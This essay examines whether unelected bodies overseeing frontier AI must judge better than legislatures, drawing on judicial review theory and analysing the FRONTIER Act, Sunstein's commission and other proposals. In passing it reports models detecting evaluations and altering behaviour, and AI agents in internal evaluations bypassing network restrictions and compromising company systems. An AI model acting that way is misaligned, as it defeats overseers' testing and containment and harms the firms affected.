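# Whether unelected AI oversight bodies can show that they judge better than legislatures

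## What the requirement says and when it applies

Many constitutional democracies let judges set aside laws passed by an elected legislature, a power called judicial review. The US Supreme Court claimed it in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). Argentina's supreme court did the same in 1887, and European states wrote it into their constitutions after each of the two world wars, often giving it to a special constitutional court. These judges rarely face voters. Presidents or legislatures choose them, some for life and some for a fixed term, and even Europe's fixed-term judges answer to the public less than a parliament does, as Nino notes in *A Philosophical Reconstruction of Judicial Review* (1993).

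Some proposals would give unelected bodies the power to overrule elected politicians on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People commonly demand that any unelected body with the power to overrule politicians be better placed than they are to reach correct decisions. Most of the argument about this demand developed in debates about courts.

In 1962 the American legal scholar Alexander Bickel named the underlying problem the counter-majoritarian difficulty. He wrote that when the Supreme Court declares a statute unconstitutional, it "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people" (reprinted in The American Prospect, 2005). Bowie (2021), in *The Contemporary Debate over Supreme Court Reform*, describes this power as the Court declining to enforce a federal law when a majority of the justices, five of nine, disagree with it. Friedman (1998),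 in *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty, Part One*, asks why, if democracy means responding to the popular will, a branch of government whose members do not answer to the people can overturn the people's decisions. Constitutional theorists have worked on the problem since Bickel named it, an effort that Chemerinsky (2012), in *It's Alexander Bickel's fault*, considers misguided and impossible.

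Some scholars doubt that courts defy majorities much. Friedman points to a line of research that the political scientist Robert Dahl began in 1957, which suggests that the justices' views never differ from those of lawmaking majorities for long. Other work questions whether legislatures express the majority's will. Both points weaken the claim that judges thwart the people's will, but judges who overrule legislatures still need a justification. Judges do not represent people better just because a legislature represents them badly, and a veto that lasts only a few years still binds people during those years, which could be long enough to settle the matter permanently in a field that changes as fast as AI.

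### From advice to override

Many unelected bodies influence what governments do without raising Bickel's difficulty. Whether a body raises it depends on what a legislature can do when it disagrees with that body.

| Power | What the body can do | What a legislature that disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Publish findings and recommendations | Ignore them |
| Regulating under a statute | Write and enforce rules within limits set by the legislature | Amend or repeal the statute |
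| Blocking single projects | Forbid one act, such as the training of a particular model | Pass a law permitting it, unless the body's power rests on a constitution or treaty |
| Invalidating statutes | Cancel a law or refuse to apply it | Seek a constitutional amendment, or wait for the body to change its mind |

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* belongs on the first rung because it calls for institutions that evaluate frontier AI and give policymakers reliable information, while democratic governments decide the rules. Bodies on the second rung have real power. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervisors, the regulatory staff who watch over firms, as having wide discretion and the power to gather information, at times with limited accountability. The legislature delegates this power to them and can take it back.

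An extra-democratic body is an unelected body that can defeat the decisions of elected institutions, and whose own decisions those institutions cannot reverse by ordinary law. A body overrides a legislature when it cancels or blocks the legislature's decision so that the decision has no effect. Bodies on the top rung are extra-democratic. Bodies on the third rung are extra-democratic only when they can block something the legislature has decided to allow and no ordinary law can lift the block. *Proceduralism and the Epistemic Dilemma of Supreme Courts* treats constitutional courts as the model case because they can strike down a law on their own. By contrast, an unelected upper chamber such as the House of Lords legislates only together with an elected one, and unelected heads of state usually have at most a limited veto.

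Courts differ in how much power they have over statutes. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006) separates strong review, in which judges may refuse to apply a statute, from weak review, in which they may only scrutinise it. New Zealand's judges may strain to read a statute in a way that respects rights, but must apply it if they cannot. British judges may declare a statute incompatible with human rights. The statute stays in force, but a minister may then use a fast-track procedure to amend it. American judges can leave a statute on the books but without effect, and some European courts can remove it from the books.

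Canada is harder to classify. Its courts may refuse to apply a law, but its legislatures may pass a law "notwithstanding" many of the rights in the national charter. They seldom do, so Waldron counts the Canadian system as strong. Tamás Györfi, a critic of strong review, raises a similar worry in the University of Aberdeen's *The debate about the justification of constitutional review* (2016): parliaments with the final say so often follow the courts automatically that their final say may become a formality. The same could happen with AI if no legislature dared to contradict an official evaluator's finding that a model was unsafe. The evaluator would then have something close to a veto, even if its formal role were only advisory, and this would strengthen the case for asking how well it judges.

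The difficulty does not arise in the same form when judges review the executive, because a court that tells an AI agency it has gone beyond its statute is enforcing the legislature's decision.

### The argument in steps

The demand for better judgement rests on a short argument:

1. Citizens have an equal claim to decide the questions that bind them all, directly or through representatives they elect.
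2. Giving an unelected body the power to override those representatives departs from this equality, and the departure needs a justification.
3. The justification on offer is that the body makes better decisions.
4. So the body must in fact decide better than the legislature it overrides.

The conclusion, called the qualification requirement, is that a body with the power to override an elected institution must have better epistemic qualification than that institution. An institution's epistemic qualification is how likely its knowledge, information and reasoning are to lead it to correct decisions on a given kind of question.

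The first step is persuasive because people still disagree after everyone has made their case. Waldron imagines a citizen who must live under a decision she thinks wrong, and who asks of those who made it, "Why them? Why not me?" Elected legislators can give the decent answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them, and that they then voted as equals, so she had as much say as she could have if everyone else was to have the same. Nine judges cannot give that answer, and neither could a board of AI scientists.

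Lafont (2016), in *The Democratic Case for Judicial Review*, disputes the second step. Lafont points out that citizens bring the cases, so a dispute over a statute is between citizens, some of whom side with the court. A right to contest laws in court may itself be a form of democratic control. Lafont grants that this does not yet show that courts are the best place to settle the dispute. The argument also supports an AI oversight body only to the extent that ordinary citizens can bring challenges before it. It gives little support to a panel that acts on its own initiative or at a developer's request.

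The third step appeals to results. Waldron calls such reasons outcome-related and contrasts them with process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to decide. A parent may have the right to decide whether to discipline a child even if another passenger on the bus would decide more wisely. Philosophers of democracy draw much the same distinction between valuing a way of deciding for its results and valuing it for something in the method itself, such as equality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Democracy*). The argument's claim of better results assumes a procedure-independent standard, a fact about which decision is correct that does not depend on how anyone reached it. Followed through, the appeal to results leads some way towards epistocracy, which gives extra political power to those judged to know more. John Stuart Mill accepted a version of epistocracy and proposed additional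 votes for the better educated.

Four positions on the requirement diverge at different points in the argument. Some people accept every step and think an insulated expert body can meet the requirement because it can judge better. Others, including Waldron, reply that legislatures judge at least as well, so the case for override fails even if better judgment would justify it. A third group objects more radically and rejects step 3, holding that better decisions are the wrong kind of justification because knowing more confers no right to rule. A fourth group denies that step 4 follows from step 3, since they think a second check can be worth having even if the checker is no wiser than the legislature. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, who regards judicial review as an extra-democratic measure of last resort, is close to this last group.

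### What a better-qualified body must have

Step 4 sounds like a single test, but a body's advantage has to meet four conditions, and it can meet some while failing others.

An oversight body's advantage in judgment has to be real. Ronald Dworkin, a leading defender of judicial review, conceded in a passage quoted by Waldron that the justices' insight into the great moral questions "is not spectacularly special". The body must also be compared with the legislature as it actually works, including its committees, hearings and outside advice. Experts may know far more than the average member of parliament about how a model behaves, but much of that advantage disappears if parliament reads their report before voting. A defender of override then has to explain why advice was not enough.

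An oversight body's claim to judge better than a legislature has to rest on the kind of question it decides. Nino argues that even experts and moral philosophers cannot weigh people's interests as well as those people can themselves. He observes that Latin America's dictatorships did not always lack expertise or good intentions, but their leaders were blind to the interests of people they had no need to deal with. Justice Antonin Scalia made a related point in a 1992 dissent that Waldron reproduces. He wrote that the public leaves judges alone while they read legal texts, but has good reason to object once they start making value judgements, which ordinary people make just as well.

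The advantage must also belong to the institution, not only to its members. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting, shows that a body with less accurate members can be more accurate as a whole. Suppose nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and 501 legislators are each right 55 per cent of the time. If they all vote sincerely and independently, a majority of the judges is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of the legislators almost 99 per cent. Real legislators vote in party blocs, so the second figure is not an estimate of how parliaments perform. But the example does show that having distinguished members is not enough to prove that a body judges well. A standard objection to epistocracy is that experts who share a training and a social background may also share blind spots. For similar reasons, Györfi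 thinks that a legislature's range of perspectives gives it an advantage over a fairly homogeneous bench.

Lastly, the people whom the body overrules have to be able to recognise its advantage, and a body might have a real advantage without being able to show it to them. Waldron, following Thomas Hobbes, argues that a procedure for settling disputes is no use if it reignites them. One cannot defend a court to opponents of abortion on the ground that it will deliver abortion rights, or an AI body to a legislature that favours rapid development on the ground that it will slow development down. The defence has to rest on features that both camps could accept as signs of good judgement before they know which way the body will rule.

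All four conditions concern knowledge and reasoning, not motivation. A legislator may understand that a bill is dangerous and still vote for it because a donor wants it or an election is close. A body free from such pressures has a motivational advantage, meaning that it is better placed to act on what it knows, though it may know no more than the legislator. Joseph Raz, as quoted by Waldron, suspects that in many countries sectarian interests move legislators so strongly that they do not try to find out what rights some people have.

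Györfi considers independence the strongest argument for constitutional courts and finds the epistemic arguments weak by comparison. But other institutions can be independent too, and Györfi suggests that some third institution might combine independence with a wider range of perspectives than judges have. Independence and good judgement require different evidence. Secure tenure and a ban on outside income show that a body is free to follow its own judgement, but they don't show whether that judgement is good. A panel with a record of accurate predictions may be knowledgeable and still favour the industry its members came from.

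### Four kinds of question

Suppose a legislature passes a law that lets companies train very large AI models without a licence, and an extra-democratic body has to decide whether to cancel the law. The body will face at least four kinds of question, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the others.

Some questions concern present facts, such as whether a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Specialists with access to the model can test for this in ways that a parliament cannot. The tests are not foolproof, since recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Even so, a technical body's claim to know better is easiest to understand and check on questions of this kind.

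Forecasts, such as how likely a catastrophe is in the next ten years if the law stands, are harder to check. Events will eventually provide some evidence, but too late for the decision, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 5 per cent was a better estimate than 1 per cent. Knowing how today's models work may help with the forecast, but how much it helps is an empirical question.

People could agree on the probability of disaster and on the medical advances the models would bring, and still disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk. Nino's doubt about experts applies fully here. Scholars also dispute whether such questions have correct answers. *Proceduralism and the Epistemic Dilemma of Supreme Courts* describes and rejects the view of the legal scholar Alex Stein, who separates fact-finding from moral and political choices and regards those choices as contestable preferences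 for democratic procedures to settle. The article argues that claims of justice are more than ideological preferences, and that constitutional courts exist to judge between them by common principles. Waldron allows that there may be a truth about rights, but insists that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about what it is. If Stein is right, trade-offs have no correct answers, so nobody can be better qualified to decide them. Otherwise, someone might be better qualified but would have trouble proving it.

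The body may also have to interpret a legal text, for example to decide whether a law violates a founding charter that forbids laws exposing the public to "unreasonable risk". Lawyers train for such work, and where the wording is precise, their training should give them an advantage over most legislators. But constitutional wording is seldom precise. Lafont stresses that abstract provisions need further specification before anyone can apply them to a case. To specify a word like "unreasonable", the lawyers on the body must decide how much risk is too much, which is the same trade-off question.

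## Which proposed AI bodies could overrule a legislature

One test of whether a proposed AI regulator would be extra-democratic is whether the legislature could overrule it by passing a statute if the regulator blocked a model the legislature wanted to allow. Most recent proposals are American, so the legislature is usually Congress. An ordinary statute needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

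### What the proposals would create

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it supplies the text for one part of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the pair had already released. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such an incident might involve the model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

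The Secretary could issue a provisional order for at most 45 days on a preliminary determination. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer could later challenge a final order in federal court. The judges could set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because they would have assessed the risk differently.

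Experts would take part in this process without controlling it. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that officer's agreement. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the Under Secretary. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but could not stop anything itself. In its regular assessments, a verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

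In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sketches a commission of about five members with a chair, because he thinks several members would deliberate better than one and bring in more perspectives. It would investigate companies, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, mostly subject to court review. He leaves open whether developers would need a licence from it, and calls the whole sketch tentative.

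Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines principles for legislation that would bind Amodei's company, Anthropic, and its competitors. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the main ones. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could use "a well-defined administrative process" to block commercial releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. "Unacceptable" is a broader standard than the FRONTIER Act's imminent catastrophe, so it would leave more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

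OpenAI's blueprint would give the government less power over developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with developers, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

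Another proposal would have the industry pay for its own regulator. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that oversees US securities brokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI version in July 2026, and the White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later it would be required to deploy a model in the United States. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) explains that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules.

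*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with publication. Each developer would keep a record of its important decisions and name the people who can stop a model. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. Nobody outside the company could stop anything at this stage, and the paper stresses that the power to warn or publish is not control. A contract would later give an outsider the power to stop a model, and a law would then make the arrangement binding.

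The proposals have less to say about who would make the decisions than about what those people could do.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who appoints and removes them | Expertise required |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | President appoints with the Senate's consent and can remove; the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary | None stated for either officer; verifiers must set out their staff's technical qualifications |
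| Sunstein's commission | Five or so members | Appointment not stated; ideally the president could remove members only for cause | None stated |
| Amodei's outline | "The government" | Not stated | None stated |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | CAISI's director reports to a Cabinet-level official | No formal test, but special hiring powers to attract technical staff |
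| FINRA-style body | A board, under a supervising agency | Unsettled; public governors outnumber industry ones at FINRA itself | Unsettled, though the work needs people who can test frontier models |

None of the five proposals requires the final decision-maker to meet a standard of judgement. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, but its standards apply to the verifiers who advise the Secretary, not to the Secretary, who makes the final decision.

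### The ruling on independent agencies

Sunstein would prefer an independent commission, meaning one whose members the president cannot dismiss over a disagreement, but a June 2026 ruling makes him doubt that Congress has the power to create one. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to bar the president from dismissing the heads of some agencies without a cause such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed members of several such agencies anyway, including Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

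In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the president, six to three, and overturned the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026), the Court held that the president must be able to remove at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* lists the FTC powers that the Court counted as executive: filling in the details of statutes, enforcing them through in-house proceedings and suing in federal court. The three dissenters argued that the Constitution's text and history and the Court's precedents let Congress limit the grounds for removal.

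An AI commission that wrote rules, fined developers and issued emergency orders would exercise the same kind of power, so the president could dismiss its members at will. Its best chance of avoiding this would be an exception like the one the Court made on the same day, by five votes to four, for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Court based that exception on the long history of independent national banking, which a new AI commission would lack. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found the two rulings hard to reconcile, asking, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" (quoted in Talking Points Memo).

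Chief Justice John Roberts allowed that some offices may carry no executive power, according to Ballotpedia. A body that only tested models and reported to Congress might be such an office, though the Court has not decided that. If it is, Congress can give an AI body either power over developers or protection from dismissal by the president, but probably not both. Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, but concedes that nobody could enforce the promise.

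The ruling weakens the motivational case for an expert commission, because the president can fire a member the day after they block a favoured company's model. It does not affect whether Congress can reverse the commission's decisions. For nine decades the law limited the president's power to fire FTC commissioners, but Congress could have repealed their rules or abolished the agency at any time, so an independent agency is not necessarily extra-democratic.

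The Supreme Court overrode Congress in this episode. Congress had protected the commissioners by statute, six justices removed the protection, and Congress cannot restore it by passing the statute again. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which is sceptical of regulation, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without having been appointed as federal officers. If the courts agreed, they could also strike down an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, even if Congress had voted for it.

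### What a legislature could reverse

Congress could reverse the decisions of every national body described above. It could pass a law permitting a model that the Secretary of Commerce had suspended, strip Sunstein's commission of its emergency powers, or end the requirement to get an industry body's approval. It could also override a supervisor whose power to stop a model came from a contract. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, so Congress would have nothing to reverse. All these bodies would hold delegated power at most, so the strict form of the qualification requirement does not apply to them.

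Congress may still find it difficult to reverse an order blocking a model. The president can fire the Secretary of Commerce, so such an order will usually have the president's support, and the president can veto a bill that lifts it. Just over a third of either chamber could then sustain the veto. Congress cannot avoid the veto by cancelling the order with a simple resolution, because the Supreme Court ended that practice in 1983. But this would be a conflict between two elected institutions, which is not the difficulty that Bickel described.

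The answer can also depend on which legislature is meant. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A state legislature that thought the federal safeguards too weak could do little about it, but Congress, which voters also elect, would be the one overruling it.

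Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, who can warn the EU's AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to act on the panel's advice. No national parliament can undo the Commission's decision by passing its own law. The EU's legislature, made up of the elected European Parliament and ministers from the member states, can amend the Act, but normally only after the Commission proposes an amendment.

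Proposed international agreements come closer to actually overruling a legislature. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would restrict the scale of AI training and halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. Verification is a key part of the plan because the members would not trust one another.

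Suppose such an agreement forbade a training run that Congress wanted to allow. In American courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty, so Congress could make the run legal at home. The United States would still be breaking the agreement, and other members might respond by resuming their own training, an outcome Congress did not vote for. Under the Dutch constitution, however, courts may not apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. The Dutch parliament therefore could not later permit the run by statute. The Netherlands would have to renegotiate the treaty or withdraw, which takes time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice.

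A national constitution could prevent the legislature from overturning an AI body's decisions by ordinary law. The body's members could be scientists, judges or randomly selected citizens. In the United States, a constitutional amendment would have to protect the decisions as well as the members' jobs, because Congress can overrule officials it cannot dismiss. None of the American proposals includes such an amendment. In its strict form, the requirement to show better judgment than the legislature therefore applies to bodies whose decisions a constitution protects, to treaty bodies in countries where treaties outrank statutes, and to the courts that review other institutions.

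### Decisions that no later law can undo

A legislature can reverse an agency's decision but not always its effects. If an agency wrongly blocks a training run, Congress can permit the run later. The delay does harm, some of which may be permanent: the developer falls behind its competitors, and patients may die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find. But if the agency wrongly permits a run and the model escapes its developer's control, Congress cannot bring the model back by passing a new statute. It also cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can use to run the model, once people around the world have downloaded them.

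Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if someone can prevent it beforehand. They describe an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents in internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. People stopped the incident, but because it happened inside the company, a review that began thirty days before a model's release could have come too late to prevent it. The incident also went unrecognised for longer than a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last.

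For such decisions, the legislature's power to reverse matters only if it can act before the effects become permanent. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while policy, "and especially legislation", moves very slowly, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would do little to help Congress act in time, because Congress would hear soonest about the decisions it could most easily reverse. The Secretary would have three days to notify congressional committees of issuing an emergency order but seven days to notify them of lifting one, by which time the training run might have resumed. The bill's section on emergency orders does not expressly require the Secretary to report a verifier's warning that led to no order, though the redacted versions of regular assessments that developers would have to publish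 might reveal some of these cases.

One could argue that the qualification requirement should also cover delegated bodies, at least when they permit something irreversible. Delegated bodies are exempt because elected representatives can overrule them. But if an agency permits a training run and the run finishes before a majority in Congress can vote to ban it, the agency has overruled that majority as completely as a court could have.

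The argument proves less than it seems to, because without any agency an unelected developer would make the same irreversible decision alone. An agency that can only block, like the Secretary under the FRONTIER Act, does not overrule Congress by doing nothing, since Congress had already left developers free to train models. A licensing agency does more, because a training run cannot lawfully start without its approval, but Congress chose to hand over that decision. Congress could have kept it by, for instance, forbidding training runs above a certain size until it voted to allow them.

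A legislature that may be unable to reverse an agency's mistake has a strong reason to examine the agency's judgement before delegating to it. The legislature therefore needs to delegate prudently, but the agency only has to judge the delegated decision better than Congress or the developer would if the decision stayed with them. It does not have to judge better than Congress in general.

A legislature can also require a delay to allow time for oversight. Amodei proposes a waiting period before developers may use a much more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model. Two weeks might be enough for an agency to examine a model and issue an emergency order. Congress could rarely pass a law in that time, so in practice the agency would still decide.

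## The view that an insulated expert body can judge better

Defenders of this view accept the qualification requirement and argue that some unelected bodies can meet it. They mostly stress the pressures on legislators when writing about courts, and voters' lack of knowledge when writing about risks such as AI. They must also explain why judging better would entitle anyone to obedience. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known explanation.

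### Raz's test of authority

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, defends a "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it directs. Raz starts from the reasons people already have. A patient has reason to get well, and a pharmacist's instructions about dosage should reflect that reason, not the pharmacist's wish to sell more pills. If the patient is likely to act on her own reasons better by treating the instructions as binding than by working out the dose herself, they bind her.

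Instructions that pass this test replace the patient's weighing of the reasons. If she treated them as one more consideration to weigh, she would again be prone to the errors they help her avoid. The pharmacist's authority covers only matters on which the pharmacist judges better than the patient, so it does not extend to her investments. Raz also exempts matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, which might include choosing a spouse.

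When an oversight body overrides a legislature, the legislature is in the patient's position. It has reasons to protect its citizens' rights and safety, and under Raz's test, an order cancelling one of its laws binds it if it would act on those reasons better by obeying. Suppose the body judges 80 out of 100 laws correctly, the legislature judges 65 correctly, and they disagree about 25. Each law is either acceptable or not, so exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Since their scores differ by 15, the body must be right in 20 of these cases and the legislature in 5. A legislature that always deferred would therefore make 15 more correct decisions. If the scores were reversed, it would make 15 fewer. When all mistakes are equally serious, a body passes Raz's test only if it is right more often than the legislature, which is the qualification requirement.

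On the same numbers, advice may be better than override. If the legislature could recognise the five disagreements in which it was right, it could follow the body's advice in the other 20 and reach 85 correct decisions. A defender of override has to argue that legislators cannot tell good advice from bad, or will not act on good advice.

The second possibility matters because Raz's test measures how well people comply with their reasons, whatever the cause, so a body with only a motivational advantage could pass it. This makes the test slightly easier to pass than the qualification requirement. Some critics think Raz's test is the wrong one for governments. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that it cannot settle whether a political authority is legitimate.

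### Judges and the pressure on legislators

Ronald Dworkin argued that "legislators are subject to pressures that judges are not", and that this is a reason to think judges are more likely to reach sound conclusions about rights (quoted in Waldron, 2009, *Judges as moral reasoners*). He called the Supreme Court a "forum of principle", where people who claim a right can expect serious consideration even if they have little political power.

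Dworkin found American officials very sensitive to the principles at stake in abortion and affirmative action, but believed they would be less so without the legal culture that judicial review sustains. If he is right, comparing American judges with American legislators understates what the courts contribute, since the courts are partly responsible for how well the legislators perform. His claim is also hard to test in the United States, which has had judicial review for over two centuries.

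*Constitutionalism beyond Manicheanism* criticizes Dworkin for making judges the heroes and the legislature the villain. In *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review*, Kaufman and Runnels (2016) reply to a different criticism, that defenders of courts care only about results. They read Dworkin as arguing that majority rule is democratic only when it respects everyone's rights, so courts that enforce those rights help make democracy possible. On this reading, Dworkin's case for courts could hold even if evidence showed that judges decide no better than legislators.

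Raz suspects that sectarian interests keep legislators from even asking what rights some people have. This argument depends more on results. But Raz adds, in a qualification Waldron also quotes, that people whom a decision will not affect may make no honest effort to find out what is just, and that sometimes only members of a group can appreciate its plight. In those cases Raz would leave the decision to the people affected. Insulation thus removes some interests that inform judgement along with some that distort it. A board with no ties to AI developers would be free of their influence, but it might also have little sense of how a delay would harm a patient waiting for a new drug.

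Bickel named the counter-majoritarian difficulty but still defended judicial review. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), he argued that judges have the time and insulation to consider a society's lasting values, while legislators must respond to immediate demands. Judges also see a statute after it has affected particular people in ways its drafters may not have foreseen. Bickel wanted judges to use this position sparingly. The New York Review of Books described the book as combining a plea for principled decisions with praise for "the passive virtues", the ways a court can restrain itself. According to Friedman in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, Bickel had disowned the book's core argument by the end of his career.

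An AI oversight body could be as insulated from politics as a court, but it would rarely have as much time to decide, because it could not wait to see what a dangerous training run does.

### What surveys say about the public and rights

Dworkin and Bickel describe the pressure on legislators but don't measure it. Doherty and Pevnick, in *In Defense of Judicial Review*, use opinion research to show where it comes from. Americans strongly support civil liberties in the abstract, and in one early study about 90 per cent said they supported free speech whatever the speaker's views. Support falls when people are asked about a particular kind of speaker. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 80 per cent would let a socialist speak in their community, 62 per cent a racist and 43 per cent an anti-American Muslim.

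This support also depends on how politicians and the media present an issue. In long interviews with the political scientist Dennis Chong, people considered both the principle and the group involved, and many quickly denied rights to suspected murderers or drug dealers. Voters act on such attitudes. In three decades of American referendums and initiatives, they approved more than three-quarters of the measures against civil rights, compared with a third of all substantive measures.

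A legislator who wants to be re-elected can gain by passing harsh laws against people whom voters dislike, especially people who cannot vote. Judges with life tenure have no such incentive. Doherty and Pevnick's example is a 1975 Texas law that withheld state money for educating children who were in the country illegally. Texas said the law would save money and deter illegal immigration. Denying jobs to adults who were there illegally would have deterred far more people, but businesses that relied on their labour would have opposed it. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Plyler v. Doe* (1982). Doherty and Pevnick point out that the majority and the dissenters both argued about what the children were entitled to, a question that legislators had little incentive to ask. They do not argue that the Court was right.

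Comparing incentives avoids a problem with comparing results. People who disagree about rights will disagree about which past decisions were correct, so they cannot agree on whether courts or legislatures have the better record. They may still agree that one institution has more reason than the other to mistreat unpopular groups. But incentives show only that judges are free to protect such groups, not that they will. Doherty and Pevnick acknowledge many cases in which judges did not protect them.

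They consider the objection that intolerant voters also influence who becomes a judge. They answer that debates over judicial appointments concern general constitutional commitments, which the public supports in the abstract, and not particular disliked groups. This is less convincing when a confirmation fight is about how the nominee will rule on abortion or guns. Still, a judge with life tenure needs to be confirmed only once, while a legislator has to face the voters repeatedly.

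Doherty and Pevnick say that their argument rests on judges' incentives, not their training. Their own evidence suggests why, since studies find political elites more tolerant than the general public, and a legislator who votes for a harsh law may therefore know that it is unjust. The advantage they identify is in judges' motivation, which could satisfy Raz's test but does not meet the qualification requirement as strictly defined. Experiments that give judges and legislators the same problem would be better evidence of how well each group reasons.

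The argument also has a limit that matters for AI. Doherty and Pevnick would leave ordinary policy to legislatures, because elections give politicians information about the public's interests and a reason to serve them. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that democracies are good at preventing widespread evils such as famine but may fail a small and distinct minority. Like a famine, an AI catastrophe could harm almost anyone, so by this reasoning legislators should have a strong incentive to prevent it. The case for insulating an AI body therefore needs the further premise that voters will not hold politicians to account for neglecting this danger until it is too late.

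### Voters and catastrophic risk

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, give reasons to believe that premise. They argue that three weaknesses cast doubt on democracies' ability to protect against existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse into something like inescapable oppression.

Most voters have little reason to become well informed, because learning about politics takes effort and a single vote almost never decides an election. They also have little reason to think carefully, because a mistaken political belief does them almost no harm, while a more moderate one may lose them friends on their own side. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer policies with visible benefits now and leave the burdens to later generations, who cannot vote them out. Many also depend on money from organisations that want quick results.

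These weaknesses do the most damage when a risk is complex, improbable or distant. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity may not arrive for millions of years. Porter and Gibbons cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a catastrophic stellar explosion has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening this century. The combined danger from existential risks could still be large, and Ord puts the total for the century at about one in six. Porter and Gibbons's example of a complex risk is misaligned AI, meaning AI whose values differ from those its makers intended. They hold that nobody can adequately understand it without a good grasp of computer science, decision theory and other demanding subjects.

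AI only partly fits Porter and Gibbons's description. The subject is complex, but the danger may not be distant. If it is only a few years away, some of the politicians who neglected it will still be in office when it arrives. The probability of a catastrophe is also in dispute. Porter and Gibbons list misaligned AI among the risks whose status people still debate, and they say their argument needs only the uncontroversial ones, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

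Porter and Gibbons direct the argument at followers of John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and concluded that they would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each and equal access to office. Porter and Gibbons point out that these people would also not know which generation they belonged to, so they would want earlier generations to have guarded against extinction. That gives them a reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They could instead let societies try other systems that protect basic liberties, such as giving more power to the well informed or choosing lawmakers by lot, and see which handle long-term problems best.

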